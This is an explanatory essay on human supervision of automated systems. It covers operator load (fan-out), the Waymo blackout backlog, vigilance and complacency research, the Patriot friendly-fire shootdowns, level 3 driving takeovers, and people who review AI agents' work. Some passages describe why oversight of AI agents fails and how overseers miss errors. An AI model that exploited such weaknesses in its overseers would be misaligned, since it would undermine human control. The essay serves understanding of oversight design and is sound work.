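*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives an equivalent formula. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the robot. The one added in the formula counts the robot that currently has the person's attention.

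The drone pilot in the earlier illustration spends 20 seconds on each request, and each aircraft can then go 100 seconds without help, so the fan-out is 100 ÷ 20 + 1 = 6. If the requests become harder and take 40 seconds each, while the neglect time stays the same, the fan-out falls to 3.5.

In practice the figure tends to be too high. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood simulated search robots and found that neglect times were consistently longer when measured without a user than in real use, because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around a small obstacle. Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. It includes checking which robot needs help and remembering what that robot was doing, as well as solving the problem and giving a command. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one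 operator could command eight to twelve robots.

Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep usefully busy, but a supervisor also needs to notice when a busy robot is doing the wrong thing. The pilot with six aircraft may not look at a given one for 100 seconds. If an attack goes wrong just after she looks away and she has 30 seconds to stop it, she will miss her chance, even at exactly the recommended load. The formula works better for machines that stop and wait when they have a problem than for machines that carry on.

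Accuracy doesn't reliably predict the review workload either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A reviewer could therefore cover about a third more work from the second system.

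All these figures are averages, so they are unreliable when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of a single robot, that ten robots would take up between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper adds that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long each one waits. If all six of the drone pilot's aircraft alert her at the same moment, the last one waits 100 seconds before she looks at it. With a time window of 70 seconds, she decides in time for only three of them.

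Machines that run the same software in the same place are especially likely to have problems at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 of the company's cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes.

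Two months later Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. They respond to requests and don't continuously monitor the cars, so they aren't strictly supervisors on the loop, but requests for their help queue in the same way. If all 70 had been free to help 1,500 stalled cars at one minute each, the last car would have waited about 20 minutes. That estimate is optimistic because some of the cars blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, workers might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

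### What the supervisor needs

A supervisor with plenty of time and only one machine to watch may still be unable to do the job. Sterz and colleagues propose that human oversight is effective if and only if the supervisor meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test, as does an organisation that ignores her decisions.
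- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and follow it through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack this, and so may a normal person whose job is so dull that her mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the override to make the results worse.

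These conditions explain why an override can fail even when the person has enough time. A recruiter with plenty of time may still have conflicting aims if her job is both to fill posts with the best-scoring candidates and to correct unfair scores. If she must file a report each time she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful score stand to avoid explaining herself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, although designers can't stop someone with bad intentions.

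"Sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge are vague terms. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, since a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions tool may need only a way to disregard its advice. That is reasonable for a definition, but an inspector still needs the time calculation to reject a particular stop button.

Gaube and colleagues arrange the conditions as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, then watches what the intervention did. To monitor the system, the overseer must have the right information available, detect it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action must exist at that moment. In their example, an AI tool flags possible bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist sees that a flag is wrong, judges that it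 endangers the patient, and changes the report.

The radiologist can correct the tool's result on one scan but can't retrain the tool. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a second layer of people, who look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and a third, who enforce rules and contracts. These layers matter most when there is too little time to save the individual case. For example, the second layer can't restore the first 2,000 records the program deleted, but it can find out why the program deleted them.

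Sterz and colleagues judge effectiveness by the supervisor's powers, knowledge and intentions, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The second test is harder to pass, because an informed, attentive and well-meaning supervisor could satisfy a generous reading of the four conditions and still do more harm with her mistaken overrides than she prevents by catching errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also favours measuring results, and lists detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery as things to measure instead of checking that an approval button exists.

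### Ways to widen the time window, and what they cost

Designers can do little to make people think faster, so they have more success giving them longer to think or reducing the harm done in the meantime.

The simplest measure is to delay each action. An email program can hold each message for a minute, and Sterz and colleagues suggest letting the overseer slow down the system's output. But this delays right actions as well as wrong ones. For the machine that errs 100 times in 10,000 actions, enough delay to remove all the late overrides would raise the number of errors stopped from 28 to 56. At one minute per action, the delays would total about 167 hours. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point about robots, noting that a slower robot can go longer without attention but takes longer to arrive.

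Making actions reversible is usually better where possible, because correct actions then go ahead at full speed. The bin for deleted records is an example, though it takes up storage, requires someone to restore the records, and keeps data that a customer may have had good reason to want erased. Many actions cannot be undone this way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it notification, not control, when an AI agent takes an irreversible step and only then consults the user.

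A limit on scope caps the damage that can happen before anyone reacts. If the deletion program must stop for approval after every 500 records, it stops after ten seconds and can wrongly delete at most 500 records without a person's agreement, instead of 2,000. But a legitimate clean-up of 100,000 records would then need about 200 approvals, and few people would read the last hundred carefully. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes grading the limits by risk. AI could handle routine data entry alone, make suggestions under human supervision in work such as content moderation, and leave the final decision to a person in surgery or the use of weapons. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends a confirmation step before actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

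Someone has to choose these limits in advance, so much of the supervisor's work happens before the machine starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that this is unavoidable for AI that takes many small actions, since reviewing each one would defeat the point of delegating. The person would set rules and the conditions under which the system must hand a matter back, then inspect the results and revise the rules. But a rule covers only dangers that its author foresaw or described well enough for the system to recognise.

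A machine also needs a safe state to enter when it loses contact with its supervisor. The deletion program can simply stop, but a drone over a crowd can't switch off its engines. The cars in the San Francisco blackout were waiting for answers or stuck in traffic, not necessarily cut off, but they show the harm that stopping can do. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks at dark junctions. In war, if a weapon stops whenever it loses its link, the enemy can easily disable it by jamming.

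Finally, earlier and clearer alerts can give the operator more time to act. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for a NATO research centre, describes an uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller. The control system adds engine power to hold position, so everything looks normal until it has no more power to add and suddenly fails. Cowen and Williams recommend telling the operator from the start that the system is compensating, how fast the situation is changing and in which direction. The operator then has minutes to deal with the propeller, rather than seconds to respond once the boat is drifting.

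The drawback is more messages, most of them about problems the machine would have handled by itself, and each one takes attention away from something else. Giving the reason for an alert helps only if the supervisor understands it, and Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations don't guarantee understanding or a reliable response. Reading the reason also uses up the time window. If the supervisor of the deletion program would need 12 seconds either to read why an alert went off or to work it out herself, the explanation is useful only if it makes her more likely to be right.

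## How well do people watch over machines that usually work?

People who watch a machine for a long time tend to miss some of its rare failures, especially when they have other work to do. If they have to take over, they often respond more slowly or less well than someone who had been doing the job all along. Psychologists have studied the first problem since the 1940s and the second since at least the 1970s. The size of each problem depends heavily on the task and on what else the supervisor is doing.

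### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known explanation of why automation can make a supervisor's job harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants, argued that designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave the operators whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which usually includes noticing that the automation has failed and rescuing the plant.

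Taking over when something has gone wrong requires more skill than running the plant normally. Yet an operator who monitors automation has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand, and gets even less as the automation improves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Her argument has three parts, about attention, skill and knowledge of the current state. Each can fail without the others.

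She held that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would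 never acquire the same skills. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Operators need time to learn what a system is currently doing. In manual plants, they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must act at once doesn't have that time, however skilled and alert she is.

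Bainbridge also described a problem that training can't fix. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine whether its decisions are accepted.

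### Attention during a long watch

The research on attention began with a military problem in the Second World War. British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines as each watch went on.

At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the task in a laboratory. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies this research to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments by others, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

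The starting detection rate matters as much as the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent. In the other two, even fresh observers detected only around 70 percent of the signals, and the rate fell to just above 50 percent, after 80 minutes in one laboratory and two hours in the other.

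Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may start to require more evidence before they report one. False reports often fall along with correct ones, which supports the second explanation. Requiring more evidence would also be sensible, because someone who has seen few signals in an hour has good reason to doubt the next faint one. People may also stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or falling asleep.

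The remedy depends on why a supervisor fails to step in. One who sees a possible fault but hesitates may act sooner if her employer explains that a mistaken pause does little harm. That won't help a supervisor who isn't paying attention, and Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

These experiments don't directly show how reliably real supervisors catch failures. A dull pointer is harder to watch than a screen with alarms, but a good machine fails far less often than 30 times an hour, and people detect rare signals less reliably than frequent ones.

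### Complacency when there is other work to do

Automation complacency is when people check a system less because it has usually been right. It shows up most clearly when they have to divide their attention, and most supervisors have other tasks besides watching the system.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants, who used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

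After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine kept changing in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

Mackworth's observers also had only one task and still got worse, but their watch was longer and their signal was a brief movement that was easy to miss. The most likely explanation for the 1993 result is that participants still had attention to spare but used it for the tracking and the fuel. That is often reasonable, and it causes problems only when the routine misses something. If a routine has behaved the same way for 20 minutes, another glance at it will probably reveal nothing new, while the fuel always needs managing.

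A supervisor who watches a machine and also answers the telephone may be fully awake and still miss a fault. An employer who wants her to catch failures should therefore consider her other duties as well as her alertness.

### Taking over after a failure

Gaube and colleagues distinguish noticing a machine's fault, which they call error detection, from taking over from the machine, which they call handover. They point out that a safe handover requires situation awareness. Psychologists use this term to mean knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, which is close to the knowledge of the current state that Bainbridge describes.

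In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, and then the program failed. Participants who had kept more control had generally stayed more aware of the situation, and those who had been less aware took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the lower awareness was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. A driver who must suddenly respond to a takeover request has a similar problem.

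A 2014 meta-analysis pooled this experiment with 17 others, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then compared that order with the order of the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
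|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was generally associated with better results when the automation worked and worse results after it broke down. The correlations show the direction and consistency of these effects but not their size, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many seconds a supervisor will lose.

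The trade-off looked steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, as systems with a human on the loop always do. In the experiments that covered this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure seems to come from only two experiments, so it is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a law.

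The results of individual experiments also conflict. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested levels between manual and fully automatic control. In the meta-analysis's coding of this experiment, situation awareness and workload both tended to rise with automation, while recovery after a failure hardly changed.

Most of the 18 experiments used students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from a laboratory task, so they prefer to study complex work directly and draw design principles from that. Their objection means that a designer who relies on the meta-analysis should test the finished system with the people who will supervise it, but it doesn't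 show that supervisors of real plants recover well.

### How much evidence is there for loss of skill?

The laboratory evidence is strongest for Bainbridge's claim about attention and moderate for her claim about knowledge of the system's current state. There is much less evidence for her claim about skill, because a student who learned a task that morning has little expertise to lose. If the student performs badly after the automation fails, the cause could be poor awareness or lack of practice, and neither would show what happens to an expert's skill over ten years.

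Medicine provides more direct evidence. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4 percent in the three months after. Bainbridge would have predicted this fall, and it happened surprisingly quickly. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of it.

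### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on its radar, partly by how the object is flying. The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode they are on the loop, and the system fires at any target that meets its criteria unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

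In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The display at a nearby Patriot battery showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew's equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry said the crew launched the Patriot missile, which is consistent with semi-automatic mode.

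The board found that several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. According to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

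A day later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him, and he fired at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had classified the object on its radar as a ballistic missile, which left the crew very little time to check. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the missile track was false and the launchers were on standby. The crew received an order to make the launchers ready, not to fire them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once they were ready.

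The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, but coalition aircraft had also flown about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. If the system mistook only one in 5,000 of those flights for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms, and only slightly more than half of its alerts would be correct. A crew that trusted every alert would fire on about eight friendly aircraft as well as the nine missiles.

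The board concluded that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also blamed unreliable identification equipment and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace.

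John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot missile system for decades, studied its crews after an Army general asked him about their apparent lack of vigilance and their uncritical trust in automation. Hawley concluded that the Army had trained crews in routine drills when they needed practice in judging ambiguous situations. He called on the Army to rethink how it divided work between crews and automation, and to expect more expertise from the crews. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

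The crew that shot down the Tornado were watching, saw the track, looked for a reply to the query and acted within the minute, so "lack of vigilance" doesn't describe them very well. They lacked knowledge of the wider situation and practice at recognising a false alarm. Requiring their approval didn't save the aircraft, because they had little to base it on except the computer's classification. The shootdown of the F/A-18 is closer to a failure of supervision on the loop, since Scharre's account suggests that the people giving the orders hadn't fully grasped what the system would do next.

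### People who check AI output

People who supervise modern AI must often judge text or code, where an error may look just like a correct answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to this work and conclude that oversight "degrades the overseer". They cite research in which people took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers supervising coding agents used similar shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

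People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own opinion. This is a particular problem for on-the-loop supervision, because the system has normally chosen its action before the supervisor begins to think about it.

In a 2025 survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work, Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research collected 936 examples of its use. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. The survey measured what people said about their thinking, not how many errors they caught, so the pattern suggests complacency but doesn't establish it. Confidence in the AI may also be justified, since skipping a check can be a good use of time when the AI is nearly always right on that kind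 of task.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so if tired supervisors approve bad work, later models may learn to produce more of it. This risk is plausible but hasn't been measured. Their work is a position paper that relies on other people's experiments, some of which concern ordinary chatbots or essay writing rather than the extra strain of approving an agent's requests one after another.

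### What training, breaks and displays can do

Supervisors can do better than the worst experimental results suggest. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis let participants experience an automation failure during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had tried this in 2008 with 24 participants, who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice significantly more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

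Older studies of attention fit this result. People who trained with frequent signals detected more in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of how frequent signals were in the test. But in an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, frequent signals increased false reports as well as correct ones. Training with many simulated failures might therefore make a supervisor more likely to stop a machine that is working properly. The Patriot crews needed practice with false alerts instead.

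Another approach is to add test faults to the real work. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport security avoids much of this problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and then telling the screener that it was a test. This also shows screeners what they missed. Such feedback is otherwise hard to give, because a missed fault may go unnoticed until it does harm. Mackworth found that feedback could reduce or eliminate the decline in performance over a watch.

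A half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could do the same. In a 1958 experiment, Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes and found that their missed signals and response times increased much less over the session. These pauses take up roughly a tenth of the watch. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest costs more, because each post needs two people. It also wouldn't prevent the whole decline, since much of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

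The evidence on varying the work is mixed. In 1959 Bakan found that people on watch missed fewer signals when they had an extra job that kept them attentive, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues found that extra jobs drew people away from monitoring the automation. An extra task probably helps a bored person until it starts to compete for attention. Findings on the number of displays also conflict. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one study in which people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout.

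Displays can make faults easier to notice. People detect stronger and longer signals more reliably, and a signal they can both see and hear works better than one they can only see or only hear. In one experiment, making the sounds louder halfway through a session improved detection for the rest of it. Bainbridge added that automation should fail obviously, unlike the control system on the uncrewed boat, which masked the seaweed around the propeller. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the effects of a breakdown, but it included too few experiments to rule this out.

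These studies provide little evidence about how long the gains last. The experiments on breaks and louder signals measured them within a single session, and those on training measured them in tests that followed, so we don't know whether a supervisor who met ten simulated failures in January will still be checking carefully in June. Since complacency comes from experience of a machine that works, a long run of good performance might well weaken the effect of the training, which would be a reason to repeat it.

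Operators need separate practice to maintain their manual skills. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Even a realistic simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise solving problems with the information they had, instead of only following procedures. She wrote that it was ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

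## What does a semi-autonomous car ask of its driver, and can drivers do it?

Some semi-autonomous cars require the driver to watch the road all the time and step in without a prompt. Others let the driver look away but require her to take over when the car signals. In experiments, drivers respond to that signal in a little under three seconds on average. Some take far longer, and even those who respond quickly may have a hand on the wheel before they know what is going on around them.

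### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback?

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the car can drive itself on any road a person could manage. The engineering body SAE International maintains the scale, and its early summary, *Automated driving*, sorts the levels partly by who monitors the road and who is the fallback, meaning whoever must drive when the system can't continue.

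At level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must monitor the road. According to *Levels of Automation*, a car industry guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, she must also always be ready to take control "with or without warning". At level 3 the car monitors the road, so the driver may look away, but she must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request.

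At level 4 the car is its own fallback. In the older SAE wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, this is the only difference between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system drives on the expectation that a human will respond appropriately to a request, while a level 4 system drives "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately". Waymo's taxis work at level 4, so their remote staff advise the cars but aren't the fallback.

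The step from level 2 to level 3 is larger than it looks from the numbers. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a level 2 system performs only part of the driving task and leaves the driver to watch the road, while systems at levels 3 to 5 perform the whole task.

A level 3 driver isn't wholly off duty between requests. Standardland's *Level 3 ADS*, an entry in a glossary of technical standards, notes that she may also intervene because of a failure that affects the driving or for other reasons. If a tyre bursts, for example, she may feel it before the car issues a request.

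Under the definitions used for weapons, a level 2 driver is on the loop, but a level 3 driver absorbed in a film is out of the loop, even though the wheel is in front of her. When the car issues a takeover request, she has to go from being a passenger to being the only driver.

### A level 3 handover, step by step

The most detailed rules for this handover are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) wrote for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems perform the driving task "instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. When the regulation took effect in January 2021, it covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The limit has been 130 km/h since January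 2023.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, detects roadworks that it can't handle. It must issue the request immediately. Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must switch off at the same moment, according to UNECE's explanation of the rules. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down.

After four seconds, the car has travelled up to 111 metres. If the driver hasn't responded by then, the warning must intensify and include a vibration or some other signal she can feel. If she still hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must not start this manoeuvre sooner unless the car or the system has failed severely.

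At 100 km/h, the car covers about 278 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at the normal limit takes another seven seconds and 96 metres. If the driver does nothing, the car therefore stops about 17 seconds and 374 metres after the request, or sooner if it has already slowed down. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds alone.

The ten seconds are a period in which the car has to keep driving while the driver gets ready, but danger may be less than ten seconds away. For a planned event, such as the end of the stretch of motorway where the system can work, the car must request a takeover early enough to finish stopping before it gets there. For an unplanned event, it can make the request only once it has detected the problem. If its sensors first detect an obstacle at 150 metres when the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the obstacle is 5.4 seconds away. The car must then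 brake or steer by itself, and Regulation 157 requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

Stopping isn't always safe either, especially in a motorway lane with a driver who may be asleep or ill. If makers could guarantee that a car would reach a safe stop after any failure, it wouldn't need a human fallback and would by definition be at level 4. Level 3 exists because makers are unwilling or not yet able to guarantee this.

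### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over, or after the dangerous event if there was no request. The average across 520 sets of results was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car.

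Much of that spread comes from what the researchers asked people to do. In one experiment participants had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another the car counted down from 60 seconds, and they took 19.8. Comparisons within the same experiment show more clearly what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
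|---|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 seconds slower | No |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower | No |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower | Yes |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower | No |
| Receiving a request, instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster | No |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster | No |
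| A sound, instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster | Yes |

A level 3 car can switch off its own screen, but it can't switch off a phone or take away a book. Holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to the takeover, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 37 metres. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than perceiving and understanding the request, which would explain why merely looking at a fixed screen adds much less delay.

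The first row of the table shows, counterintuitively, that drivers with more time take over more slowly. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver who has half a minute may reasonably check her mirrors and adjust her seat first, so her takeover time measures how long she chose to spend.

The same distinction matters for the best-known measurement in this research, which comes from takeover requests made when nothing dangerous was about to happen. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people in a driving simulator either monitor the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to resume control. Drivers reading the newspaper took longer to respond, and their times varied more. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) gives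 the simulated speed as 70 miles an hour and the range of response times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the quickest driver would have travelled about 60 metres before taking over and the slowest about 800.

The 25.7 seconds is relevant to planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, which are likely to be far more common than emergencies. It doesn't show what a driver can manage in an emergency, though people often cite it as if it did. Under Regulation 157, the car would already be stopping by the time a driver that slow took over.

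Such people don't show up in average takeover times. Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones, and in the pooled studies the conditions with slower averages also had much more variation between drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, point out in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions happen in the slow tail. If only 2 percent of drivers failed to respond within ten seconds, a fleet whose cars issued 10,000 requests a day would leave 200 cars a day to stop by themselves on motorways.

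It is also unclear how well the experiments represent an owner's everyday driving. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant at Delft University of Technology went through nine takeovers in a simulator at 100 km/h. Participants did a demanding memory task until the request came, 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started and seven seconds before the car would reach a crash scene. This is a sensible way to collect many takeovers quickly, but somebody who has used a level 3 car for a month without a single request is in a very different position. If drivers are already one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, results from a series of nine probably overstate how well that owner would respond.

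Simulators might overstate how long drivers take to respond, because drivers in a simulator know they aren't in danger. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, with averages for individual manufacturers ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But those drivers were testing prototypes and expected trouble, so their times don't establish how quickly an ordinary owner would respond.

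### Touching the wheel and driving well

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define the start of manual driving in two ways. Some define it as the moment the driver is physically ready, for example when her hands return to the wheel. Others define it as her first conscious input, which they usually take to be turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel.

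Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure, partly because drivers get physically ready about as fast in a complicated situation as in a simple one. Grabbing the wheel seems to be close to a reflex, but deciding what to do with it takes longer when the situation is complicated. Even the second measure doesn't show whether the driver turned the right way.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that how quickly drivers looked up and pressed the button to switch modes depended mainly on how aware they were of the situation. How soon they made a deliberate input depended more on their spare mental capacity, and drivers with less spare capacity were consistently later. A warning that makes people look up faster may therefore do little for a driver whose mind is still occupied with something else.

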